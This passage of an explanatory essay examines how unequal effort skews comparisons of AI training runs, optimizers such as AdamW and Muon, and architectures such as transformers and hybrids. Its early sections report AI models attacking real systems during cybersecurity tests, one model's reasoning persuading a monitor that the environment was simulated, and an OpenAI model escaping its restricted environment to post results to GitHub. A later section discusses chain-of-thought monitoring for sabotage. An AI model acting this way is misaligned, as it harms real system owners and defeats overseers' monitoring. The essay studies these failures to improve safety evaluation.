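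Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in the assessments in its earlier risk reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. This lower confidence does not mean that Model 2 was less safe. In the report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. That rating covers the company's models broadly, so it can't be used to compare Model 2 with Mythos 5.

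Axios does not report the two models' alignment scores, how much safety training or testing each received, or how many other exploratory versions there were. No public source appears to report what Model 2 would have scored after the preparation that Mythos 5 received for release, so outsiders cannot tell which run was safer.

The missing count matters because a developer can use exploratory models to choose methods for the next release. If it tries many methods and keeps the one with the best safety score, the winner's curse applies even if none of the exploratory models was a candidate for release.

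### How a wider search found a fourth incident

The investigation into Anthropic's cybersecurity tests shows how a model's record can get worse without the model changing. In the tests, Claude models were told to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open, and some models attacked real systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents.

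In August, while gathering material for METR's planned independent investigation, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had looked better on this measure than the models in the first three incidents only because Anthropic had not searched these transcripts.

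Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Because it added nothing to the list, as further searching had in August, the total of four is much more trustworthy than the original three. The incidents still can't be used to rank the models, since a model that spent more time in the faulty tests had more chances to do harm.

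Closer study also changed Anthropic's view of the incidents it already knew about. In July, it had called them closer to operational failures, largely because the models had described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. It later found two kinds of misalignment: the models had read the evidence in a biased way, and they had pursued the task recklessly. Researchers reached this view by restarting the models from different points in the transcripts, changing the evidence they were shown and examining their internal activity.

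One of the models was an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. It stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real, which made it look much better than Mythos 5. But when Anthropic reran parts of the session, the model usually continued the attack, so its restraint in the original transcript was probably not typical.

Anthropic had not yet studied the early Opus 4.6 snapshot in this way. It said that it had found the incident much later, and that the snapshot belonged to an older model trained on a significantly different mix of environments. Those are sensible reasons for studying it last. But Anthropic's preliminary view that this fourth incident was no more severe than the others is based on less investigation, and closer study had already made the first three look worse.

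Equal monitoring would not completely solve the problem either, because a model that argues well for its mistakes can get a better record from the same monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have caught the other incidents but missed the one Anthropic considered most concerning, which involved Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated.

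### Concentrating on the riskiest runs

There is a good case for doing most of the safety work on the most capable and most widely used models. A weakness in a test environment that is harmless with a less capable model can be dangerous with a more capable one. OpenAI asked its long-running model to improve the training of a small language model and to post the results only on the company's internal chat. The long-running model also found public instructions to submit results to the code-sharing site GitHub, and spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to do so. Earlier models had given up on that step.

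The benefit of safety work also depends on how much a model is used. If two models each do something harmful once in 10,000 sessions, and safety work would halve that rate for either, the work would prevent an average of 50 harmful actions on a model used in a million sessions and 0.5 on a model used in 10,000.

Public release is a poor guide to exposure, though. Two of Anthropic's four incidents involved models that the public never used, the early Opus 4.6 snapshot and the research model. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI's October account of the new restrictions, acknowledges that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. Such models can already be highly capable. OpenAI's earlier monitoring had focused on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work, and left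 out some other runs that used tools. The August rules closed part of that gap.

A developer that concentrates safety work on one run learns less about the others. For example, two runs might each produce 20 serious violations, with no more than one in any session. The developer monitors every session of the first run and a random 5% of the second run's sessions. Even if the monitor catches every violation in the sessions it checks, there is a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) that it finds none in the second run. The developer could then infer very little about that run's behaviour from its clean record, and would have no failures from which to learn how well the run responds to repair.

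Developers could fill some of these gaps in knowledge cheaply. Monitoring costs grow with the amount of inference, so at OpenAI's rate of 20%, fully monitoring a run that uses a hundredth as much inference as the largest one would cost about a hundredth as much. A developer could afford to monitor several small runs it did not plan to pursue, and could give some of them the full safety training too. The results might not carry over to the largest models, which are dangerous because of their persistence and skill, but OpenAI already relies on smaller runs for evidence about whether its largest one should go ahead.

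## Optimizers compared with equal and unequal tuning

Researchers who compare optimizers can measure the score that is missing from comparisons of frontier runs, because their models are small enough to train hundreds of times. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers it learns, at each step of training. The experiments measure how fast models learn rather than how safely they behave, but the bias is similar. People who propose a new optimizer often tune it carefully and compare it with an older one that has had less tuning.

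At each step, the computer measures the model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts a batch of text. It also works out the gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss fastest. The optimizer then moves the parameters roughly the opposite way. AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, updates a parameter $w$ like this:

$$w_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\, w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

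Here $m$ is a running average of recent gradients, $v$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the steps, and the weight decay $\lambda$ pulls every parameter towards zero. Both are hyperparameters, which the developer sets and the model does not learn.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that a bad setting can ruin a run. With AdamW, a 1.2-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 2.905 at a learning rate of 0.002 and 2.916 at 0.004. At 0.008, training failed and the loss was 7.347.

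### Eleven optimizers after a thorough search

Papers had claimed that new optimizers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Many of them compared the new optimizer with AdamW using settings copied from GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in those AdamW settings, a model with 100 million parameters trained up to twice as fast.

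They then compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models on one to eight times the "Chinchilla-optimal" amount of text, which is about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. Earlier research had found that this ratio makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

For each optimizer, the researchers started from settings close to those in the paper that introduced it. They varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no single change helped. In one example, AdamW's loss fell from 3.298 to 3.263 after they halved the batch size and lengthened the warm-up, the period in which the learning rate gradually rises. This kind of search can miss improvements that require changing two settings together.

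The researchers ran the full search for six combinations of model size and data. For six more, they searched only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with scale: four for AdamW and one for Muon, a newer optimizer. Every optimizer therefore went through the same procedure, but the number of trials differed.

To measure speed, they estimated how much text AdamW would need to match another optimizer's final loss. A speedup of 1.4 means AdamW would need 40% more text. This measure excludes the extra time that some optimizers take per step, which earlier papers had put at under 10% with good engineering.

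No optimizer exceeded 1.4 times AdamW's speed. The fastest, such as Muon and SOAP, treat each matrix of parameters as a whole, whereas AdamW rescales every parameter separately. These matrix-based optimizers were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that size they no longer improved results on other benchmarks. After the longest runs, the average benchmark score was 67.0 for Muon and 67.2 for AdamW.

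### How much of the shrinkage came from tuning

Speedups multiply, so the equation for runs A and B becomes a product:

$$\text{claimed speedup} = \text{equal-effort speedup} \times \text{speedup from tuning the baseline}$$

If a new optimizer looks twice as fast as a poorly tuned AdamW but is only 1.3 times as fast as a well-tuned one, poor tuning inflated the speedup by a factor of about 1.5. If the speedup then falls from 1.3 on small models to 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters, model size accounts for a further factor of about 1.2. This split is approximate because the original claims came from experiments with different models and data.

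Individual speedup claims suggest that tuning plays a large role. SOAP's developers, who tuned their AdamW baseline separately, claimed a speedup of 1.4, and Wen and colleagues measured 1.2 to 1.3. Several claimed speedups of 2 relied on weaker baselines and shrank much more. Some baselines were weak despite careful tuning. The developers of another optimizer, Sophia, tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software shuffled the training data incompletely, which made higher learning rates unstable. The learning rate they chose suited that software but made for a weak baseline elsewhere.

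The further decline at 1.2 billion parameters is harder to interpret, because the researchers tested fewer optimizers in their largest runs and predicted most of the settings from smaller models. Kron, a matrix-based optimizer, tied with Muon in the longest runs at 520 million parameters but has no result at 1.2 billion. The table gives each optimizer's lowest loss at 1.2 billion parameters, with the number of settings tried in brackets. NAdamW is a variant of AdamW.

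| Text, as a multiple of the Chinchilla-optimal amount | AdamW | NAdamW | Muon | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.904 (20) | 2.902 (1) | 2.886 (2) | 2.940 (1) |
| 2 | 2.836 (1) | 2.833 (1) | 2.827 (2) | 2.829 (1) |
| 4 | 2.787 (1) | 2.785 (1) | 2.780 (2) | 2.783 (1) |
| 8 | 2.752 (1) | 2.749 (1) | 2.748 (1) | 2.749 (1) |

AdamW's 20 settings gave it little advantage, since its predicted settings were already within 0.003 of the best. But errors that small matter, because Muon leads AdamW by only 0.004 in the last row. Doubling AdamW's text from four to eight times the optimal amount lowered its loss by 0.035, so a lead of 0.004 is equivalent to roughly 8% more text. If a fuller search had lowered Muon's loss by another 0.003, its advantage would have grown to about 15%. In the third row, Muon beat AdamW with a learning rate of 0.004, but with 0.008 its loss would have been 2.793, higher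 than AdamW's. SOAP's poor result in the first row may also come from its single setting.

Wen and colleagues also fitted curves to their results and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. The predicted difference is about 0.002, less than the typical error of either curve, so it is weak evidence that Muon's advantage disappears.

Better rules for scaling the settings may prevent much of the decline. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) adjusted the learning rate by a theoretical rule as models grew wider, and reduced the weight decay per step in proportion to width. Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers left the settings unchanged as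 models grew, the gains quickly vanished. With a scaling rule that suits AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at the largest size.

Qiu and colleagues warn that a constant weight decay $\lambda$ happens to work well for AdamW but can be far from optimal for Muon. Wen's team adjusted only Muon's learning rate as models grew, so its weight decay may have become a poor fit.

A follow-up paper supports the same conclusion. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), Wen, Dang and colleagues replaced weight decay with Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each parameter matrix fixed. At 1.2 billion parameters, this raised Muon's speedup over AdamW with ordinary weight decay from about 10% to between 20% and 30%. But Hyperball helps AdamW too. On a public benchmark that counts training steps, it cut the steps AdamW needed from 5,625 to 4,875,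 while Muon needed 3,325 with or without it. Part of the gain over AdamW may therefore come from Hyperball rather than Muon. Changing Muon's learning-rate schedule can reproduce Hyperball's training behaviour, according to *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026).

These results suggest that tuning explains most of the drop from 2 to about 1.3 or 1.4, and probably part of the later drop to 1.1. Model size may still matter, but its effect is uncertain because researchers still disagree about the best way to scale each optimizer's settings.

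### Why identical settings are unfair

Giving every optimizer the same settings can make a comparison unfair. In Wen's experiments, the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, while Kron needed about 0.5 to beat AdamW. Using 0.1 for all three would favour AdamW, even if nobody had given it extra attention in that experiment. The equation for AdamW suggests one reason for such differences. Each step shrinks a parameter by a fraction $\eta\lambda$, the learning rate times the weight decay, so an optimizer that needs a different learning rate will often need a different weight decay too.

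*Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) is a recent example of unequal tuning in image recognition, where the new optimizer was the one left untuned. To make the comparison fair, the researchers replaced AdamW with Muon and kept every other setting the same, including learning rates that earlier researchers had tuned for AdamW. They acknowledge that tuning Muon would probably improve it further, and describe their results as a lower bound on its potential.

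### Loss curves that cross

Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of optimizers can change late in training, so stopping weak candidates early to save compute could eliminate the eventual winner. Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run, and the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as it falls. In one of their examples, changing only the weight decay made the loss fall faster at first but level off at a higher value. Hyperball starts slightly behind ordinary weight decay and overtakes it as the learning rate falls.

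A developer might compare two runs halfway through, stop the one with the higher loss and use the saved compute to tune the other. If the stopped run would have moved ahead during the decay, nobody finds out, and the finished run's good result seems to confirm the choice. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing optimizers only at the end of training. Comparing short runs that each complete their own decay avoids this problem and uses less compute, but the optimizer that does best in short runs may not do best in longer ones.

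Muon was the best optimizer at one times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, with a lead of 0.011 over Kron at 520 million parameters. According to the paper, SOAP and Kron overtook it at eight times that amount, but their recorded leads are only 0.001 or 0.002, less than the 0.003 that the researchers required before changing a setting. This is good evidence that Muon loses its lead in longer runs, but only weak evidence that it falls behind.

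### Two careful comparisons that disagree

Careful tuning has not produced an agreed ranking. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models using about 30,000 GPU-hours. On their 720-million-parameter model, two modified forms of AdamW, AdEMAMix and Mars, outperformed the rest by a wide margin. Wen's team did not test AdEMAMix but found Mars slower than the matrix-based optimizers.

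Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. Semenov's team did most of its tuning with batches of about 20,000 or 100,000 tokens, while Wen's used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisier gradients, which should favour optimizers that average out noise, such as AdEMAMix and Mars. This explanation fits AdEMAMix better than Mars. In Semenov's tests, Mars did poorly with the smallest batches, improved with larger ones, and came second at 720 million parameters with batches of a million tokens.

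The range of learning rates is another possible explanation. Semenov and colleagues tried values up to 0.002 on a smaller model. SOAP and a version of Muon did best at that maximum, so they might have done better still at higher values. Wen's team generally found the best values between 0.004 and 0.008 for its 520-million-parameter model. Semenov's team also chose most settings on short runs and kept them for longer ones. When it retuned the small model for a run eight times as long, SOAP and Muon narrowed the gap with AdEMAMix.

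Some choices that seem neutral also changed the ranking. Researchers often keep the default weight decay and final learning rate in popular training software. In earlier work with such defaults, SOAP had beaten AdamW. Semenov's team changed these values and found that AdamW beat SOAP under otherwise similar conditions.

Even perfect tuning might not produce a single ranking of optimizers. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) tuned five optimizers separately at each batch size. SOAP was best at batch sizes from 128,000 to about a million tokens, but at two million Shampoo was best and SOAP was third. An equal-effort comparison therefore has to specify the training conditions as well as the effort. The experiment did not include AdEMAMix or Mars, so it cannot settle the disagreement between Wen's and Semenov's teams.

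### Setting a tuning budget in advance

A benchmark can limit how much tuning each optimizer gets. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* introduced AlgoPerf, in which entrants submit a training method and the organisers measure how long it takes to reach a fixed level of performance on several tasks. Every entry runs on the same hardware with the same models. AlgoPerf has two sets of rules:

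- **External tuning:** Entrants supply a range or list of settings that must be the same for every task. The organisers sample several settings, run them all on each task and count the best result.
- **Self-tuning:** Entrants supply one configuration for every task. A method may adjust its own settings during training, but the time this takes counts towards its score.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) analyses the original AlgoPerf competition, which also included held-out variants of the tasks. A form of Shampoo won under external tuning, and Schedule-Free AdamW, which needs no planned decay of the learning rate, won under self-tuning.

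Schedule-Free AdamW also came first among the 13 self-tuning entries that Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*. The second-placed entry was nominally AdEMAMix, but its settings made it practically identical to AdamW. The organisers describe it as a very well-tuned AdamW, and it beat nearly all the newer methods. Muon's best entry came sixth but would have come first if the targets had been 12% easier. The ranking therefore depends on the benchmark's targets, even when every entry follows the same tuning rules.

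Giving entrants the same number of tuning trials cannot equalise what they already know. The original AlgoPerf paper found that a method needs a range of settings suited to its tuning budget, and after years of work on AdamW, researchers know much better where to look for its best settings than for those of less-studied methods.

Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, measured how the size of the budget matters. They gave AdamW and Muon 23 candidate settings each on four small models. They then calculated how far, on average, the best of a random selection would fall short of the best of all 23:

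| Settings tried | AdamW's shortfall | Muon's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

A small tuning budget therefore hurts Muon more, even when both optimizers get the same number of trials. Akhtar and colleagues caution that these figures depend on the candidates they chose, and that 23 settings may cover one optimizer's useful range better than the other's.

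The same experiment shows the effect of engineering work. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs when both optimizers had equal data. AdamW did better on the two language models when training time was equal, because Muon's updates took 56% to 63% of that time and AdamW's took about 9%. The researchers used a basic implementation of Muon, and a faster one could reverse the equal-time result without changing how the optimizer learns.

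### Larger models in 2026

Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) ran the largest of these comparisons in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, training models with up to 72 billion parameters (8 billion active per token) on up to 3 trillion tokens. Muon and SOAP consistently reached a lower loss than AdamW, and the advantage grew with very large batches. This is good evidence that matrix-based optimizers remain useful well beyond 1.2 billion parameters.

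It is weaker evidence about the size of their advantage, because NVIDIA did not tune each optimizer separately. To save compute, the company transferred the learning rate from one optimizer to another by matching the typical size of their updates. Wen's team had criticised an earlier comparison of Muon and AdamW that used a similar method, because AdamW performed better with higher learning rates. Qiu and colleagues argue that the method also scales Muon's learning rate incorrectly as models grow. The method could have made either optimizer perform worse than it would have with separate tuning.

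In the 72-billion-parameter comparison, the Muon run also used batches twice as large as the AdamW run's, and only the Muon run built up to its full batch size gradually. Muon's average score was higher in coding (63.5 against 59.0) but lower in mathematics (80.8 against 84.0).

The standard version of SOAP became unstable with large batches, and on a model with 8 billion parameters, training diverged and the result was much worse than AdamW's. Khona and colleagues traced the problem to updates that relied on outdated gradients, so they changed SOAP to include the current gradient and to refresh its calculations at every step. This version matched Muon, and a further change put it slightly ahead. If they had dropped SOAP after the failed run, their results would have made AdamW look like the better optimizer for large models.

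## Transformers and the architectures that received less work

Replacing an optimizer means changing one part of the training software, but replacing an architecture, the arrangement of calculations inside a network, can also mean giving up chips, software and experience that suit the old one. An early lead between architectures may therefore last longer than one between optimizers, and it is harder to test.

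Most language models are transformers, which use a calculation called attention to let each token draw on all the tokens before it. Before transformers, researchers mostly used recurrent networks for language. These read text in order and update a fixed-size summary called a state. Convolutional networks, long the standard for images, pass small filters across each image.

### How an early lead grows

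Dotan and Milli's main example is the 2012 ImageNet contest in image recognition. AlexNet, the only deep learning entry, misclassified 16.4% of the images, about 10 percentage points fewer than the runner-up. By 2014, nearly all entries used deep learning. Yet one team's deep learning models had won four other vision contests in the 16 months before AlexNet's win without causing such a shift. Dotan and Milli think ImageNet's size made the difference. It had about 1.5 million images, compared with 20,000 in its main predecessor, so the result persuaded researchers that more data and computing power would bring further progress. Companies then wrote software and designed chips for deep learning, which made the next deep learning project cheaper but helped other methods much less.

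In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says that a research idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than the alternatives. Deep learning lost this lottery for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were slow at multiplying large matrices. Graphics chips (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, turned out to be good at it. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. A method can therefore do badly because the available tools don't suit it, though deep learning's recovery shows that a neglected method can still succeed later.

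Today's AI chips are so specialised for matrix multiplication that some model designs run badly on them. Capsule networks, an alternative to convolutional networks, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. Hooker estimates that a new generation of chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, which few would commit to an unproven idea. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern that chips built for transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion models.

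Poor software can lead a fair-minded researcher to reject a faster architecture. Suppose a new architecture would train 10% faster than a transformer if both had equally good software, but its current software runs it at half that speed. The researcher measures 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 times the transformer's speed and drops it. Better software would reverse the result, but people have little reason to write it for an architecture that looks slow.

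Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) argue in *Should attention be all we need?* that skills and expectations also make switching harder. Researchers have learned by experience how to make neural networks work, and they can expect colleagues to take an interest in the results. Each project on the favoured approach makes the next one easier, so over time the choice increasingly favours using what works over exploring something else. They conclude that the only way to find out whether an alternative would be better is to put a similar amount of time and energy into it.

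The optimizer benchmarks do not go that far, because they equalize tuning budgets but not researcher-hours. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li give the example of Bayesian models, which represent uncertainty with probabilities and have received far less work than neural networks. For runs A and B, the high effort in $Y_B(h)$ would have to include years of other people's work. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li suggest spreading research funds more widely, but regard this as partly a question of values, because nobody knows which approach is best.

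This argument is hard to refute, because anyone whose method loses can say that it needed more researcher-hours. But researchers can test part of the argument by giving an old architecture some of the work it missed.

### Older image networks with newer training

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network from 2015 that became the usual baseline for new image models. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, kept its architecture and modernised its training. They used a different optimizer, blended training images together and made 600 passes through the data instead of the original 90. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.3% to 80.4%. A version of the recipe with 100 passes and smaller images reached 78.1%, so more than half of the gain did not depend on longer training.

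DeiT-S, a vision transformer about the same size, originally scored 79.8%, 4.5 points above the original ResNet-50. To compare the two more fairly, Wightman and colleagues developed a training recipe for each, with 300 passes and the same batch size, and trained both networks with both recipes. They tested the resulting models on the standard ImageNet images and on a newer set called ImageNet-V2.

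| Network | ImageNet, ResNet recipe | ImageNet, DeiT recipe | V2, ResNet recipe | V2, DeiT recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% | 68.1% | 69.2% |

On the standard images, each network scores higher than the other when both are trained with its recipe, so a researcher who used a single recipe could get either result. When each network is trained with its own recipe, DeiT-S leads by 0.5 points, so better training removed about 4 points of the original 4.5-point lead. The remaining lead is probably real, because repeating the ResNet training with 100 random seeds gave a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, and DeiT-S has a larger lead on V2.

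Changes to the network itself can also help an old design catch up. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) combined design choices that researchers had mostly studied separately over the previous decade. The resulting convolutional network competed well with the leading vision transformers of the time.

Many researchers still believed that transformers would outperform convolutional networks with enough data. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) states that large vision transformers beat ResNets by a significant margin on larger datasets. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) point out that many of the papers supporting this belief compared transformers with the original ResNet. They trained a newer family of convolutional networks, NFNets, on about 4 billion labelled images and fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The largest reached 90.3% accuracy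 after about 110,000 core-hours of initial training on TPU-v4, a Google AI chip. Two published transformers had reached 90.2% and 90.3%, and Smith and colleagues estimate that training them would take 120,000 and 130,000 core-hours on the same chip. A third reached 90.45%, with training estimated at 280,000 core-hours.

The comparison is not fully controlled. Smith and colleagues took the transformers' accuracy from earlier work that used a different version of the image collection. NFNets were also optimised for TPU-v4 and do less well on other chips, so the similarity in training compute partly depends on the hardware. Even so, the results cast serious doubt on the idea that only transformers benefit from very large datasets.

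In both cases the older design roughly caught up with transformers but did not clearly outperform them, so image researchers probably lost little accuracy by switching. They also gained a design that handles both images and text. These cases may not be typical, because a researcher who revives an old architecture has more reason to publish if it catches up than if it fails. The older networks also benefited from work on transformers, since Wightman and colleagues used a combination of image-altering methods that DeiT's developers had already used.

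### Hybrids and transformers under matched training

In language, the main challengers to transformers are newer recurrent designs, including state-space models such as Mamba2. Their simplified updates let a computer process a whole training text in parallel. Hybrids combine such layers with attention. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these designs with transformers of up to about a billion parameters, using the same data, optimizer settings and tests. The hybrid has three layers of a recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet for every attention layer. The table gives each design's average error, in bits per byte, in predicting text from mathematics, code and question-answering tests, where lower is better.

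| Nominal size | Transformer | Mamba2 | Gated DeltaNet | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 1.155 | 1.146 | 1.080 | 1.077 |
| 370 million | 0.839 | 0.843 | 0.795 | 0.799 |
| 1 billion | 0.682 | 0.718 | 0.677 | 0.669 |

The hybrid beat the transformer at every size, though it has somewhat more parameters at the same nominal size. To allow for this, Merrill and colleagues fitted a curve to each architecture's loss on ordinary text:

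$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. With both exponents set to 0.22, $B$ is 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. The transformer would therefore need about 1.8 times as many tokens, $(94.9/83.7)^{1/0.22}$, to make the last term as small as the hybrid's. With the exponents free to vary, the projected saving in tokens grows from a factor of 1.3 at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 at 70 billion.

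These projections extend far beyond the models they are based on. For a training budget of $10^{22}$ operations, the hybrid's projected loss is 0.042 lower, but the 95% interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. The hybrid's lead in the table also shrinks, from 0.078 to 0.013.

A pair of 7-billion-parameter models provides stronger evidence. Olmo Hybrid reached the same loss on web text as Olmo 3, a transformer, with 35% fewer tokens, and the same score on the MMLU knowledge test with 49% fewer. Merrill and colleagues kept most, but not all, of the settings from Olmo 3, so if the settings suited either model better, it was probably the transformer. They chose their hybrid from several variants, so some winner's curse is possible, but every Gated DeltaNet hybrid they tried at 1 billion parameters beat the transformer.

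*Flash PD-SSM* (2026) also reports that a hybrid beat a transformer at 100 million parameters, averaging 40.9% accuracy against 39.3%. This is weaker support because the hybrid's developers were testing their own design.

The hybrid lost part of its advantage in post-training, the later training that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions. Merrill and colleagues reused most of Olmo 3's recipe. After the first stage of post-training, the hybrid led on MMLU by 80.5 to 74.9 but trailed on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, by 66.2 to 69.6. After the last stage, the hybrid scored 10.1 on the AIME and the transformer scored 23.5. The researchers expect that training data adapted to the hybrid could improve its reasoning.

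Immature software also caused problems. The hybrid's scores dropped sharply unless the researchers turned off two speed features in the program that runs the model. The hybrid had been about as fast as the transformer or faster, but turning off one of these features made it slower. Storing the hybrid's state more precisely kept its scores about the same when that feature was turned back on, so the problem is probably fixable.

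The recipe and the software had both been refined for transformers. A developer who compared only the finished models on competition mathematics would choose the transformer and might conclude that it was the better architecture for reasoning, without knowing what the hybrid would have scored with a recipe of its own.

### Why transformers won in the first place

Recurrent networks were the established choice for language when transformers overtook them in machine translation in 2017. The transformer was then in run B's position, with less accumulated work behind it. Most of the money, specialised software and researchers' time went into transformers later. Self-fulfilling selection would have helped the recurrent networks, so it cannot explain the transformer's first success.

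Hardware did play a part in the transformer's success. Recurrent networks processed text one step at a time, whereas transformers process many tokens at once, which *ConvNets vs. Transformers* (2021) credits with greatly improving training efficiency. By Hooker's definition, this was partly luck in the hardware lottery, but it was still a real advantage for anyone training a model on the chips available.

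Recurrent networks also have a weakness that better chips would not remove. Their state has a fixed size, so they cannot store every detail of a long enough text. When Merrill and colleagues tested models on recalling one entry from a list of 128 zeros and ones, a recurrent model was right about 68% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The transformer was nearly perfect. More tuning might improve the recurrent model's score at this length, but it would still fail on a long enough list.

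The transformer's advantage over some rivals also grows with scale. In the table above, Mamba2 is slightly ahead at 60 million parameters and clearly behind at 1 billion. A developer who had chosen between them based on the smallest models would have dropped the transformer, which did better at the larger size. The result would be more conclusive if the researchers had tuned the settings separately for Mamba2.

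This is good evidence that transformers deserved to replace the recurrent networks of 2017, but it is much weaker evidence about what recurrent networks could become with further work. After most developers dropped them, researchers found ways to train them in parallel, and the resulting layers improve on a pure transformer when combined with some attention.

Gated DeltaNet layers take the same kinds of input as attention layers, so Merrill and colleagues could put them into an existing transformer design and keep most of its training recipe. Researchers can reuse much less of that design and recipe for capsule networks and Bayesian models. The successful revivals therefore provide little evidence about the options that differ most from transformers, which are also the ones that unequal work would hurt most.

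### Readable reasoning as a reason to choose a design

Safety work can favour a design in a similar way. Many language models write out a chain of thought, their reasoning, before they answer, and developers use monitors to search it for signs of bad intentions. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this "a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute.

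A chain-of-thought monitor is useless for a model that reasons entirely in internal numbers, so a safety case that depends on one restricts which models a developer can build. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), the most advanced AI systems must "keep looking like LLMs with monitorable chains-of-thought". Developers might have to intervene in training to keep the reasoning readable, or train a second model to translate it into text. They would also need to show that a model could not cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down.

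Two models might each attempt sabotage in 100 out of 10,000 tasks. One reasons in text, and its monitor catches 80 of the attempts. The other reasons internally, and the less developed tools for examining it catch 20. Both are equally inclined to sabotage, but the first is much safer to use because only 20 of its attempts go undetected, compared with 80 for the second. It makes sense to prefer the first model, even if its monitor is better only because more people have worked on it.

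The preference becomes a bias if the developer concludes that models that reason in text behave better, or that nobody could monitor models that reason internally equally well. The example supports neither conclusion. With as many years of work, the tools for monitoring internal reasoning might also catch 80 attempts, but they will probably not get that work if developers avoid the models that need them.

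People can read text without special tools, and this advantage doesn't come from unequal safety work. Wrongly rejecting a design that reasons internally may also mean only a less capable or more expensive model, while wrongly trusting one could allow serious harm. A developer can therefore reasonably require stronger evidence before adopting such a design, while still funding research into how to monitor it.

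But readable reasoning is not always reliable. Mythos 5's reasoning, for example, misled a monitor that Anthropic tested on its cybersecurity incidents. Training can also change how openly a model reasons. A developer that chooses a design for its readable reasoning therefore has to keep checking how much its monitor catches as training continues.

This argument doesn't favour transformers over hybrids as such either, because Olmo Hybrid also learned to write out long reasoning. But a hybrid may have less need to write its steps down if it can keep track of more of them internally, which would leave a monitor with less to read. Merrill and colleagues tested how well models could follow a series of swaps between variables in a program. The transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the series grew longer, while the hybrid's stayed nearly perfect. Whether hybrids write down fewer steps in practice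 is unknown, and Merrill and colleagues leave the safety of hybrids to future work.

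## Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

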